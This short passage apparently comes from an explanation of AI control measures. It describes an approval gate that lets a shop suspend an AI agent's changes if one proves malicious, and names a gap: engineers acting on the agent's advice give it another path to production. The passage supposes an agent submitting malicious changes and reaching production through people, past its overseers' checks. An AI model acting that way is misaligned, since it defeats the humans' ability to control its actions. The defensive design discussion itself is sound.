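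Finally, the gate gives the shop one place to stop the agent. If a change turns out to be malicious, the shop can suspend all approvals of the agent's work while the website keeps running. This works however well people review, but only if the proof is right that the agent has no other path to production. Engineers could still follow the agent's advice, so the shop would also have to cut off their access to the agent.
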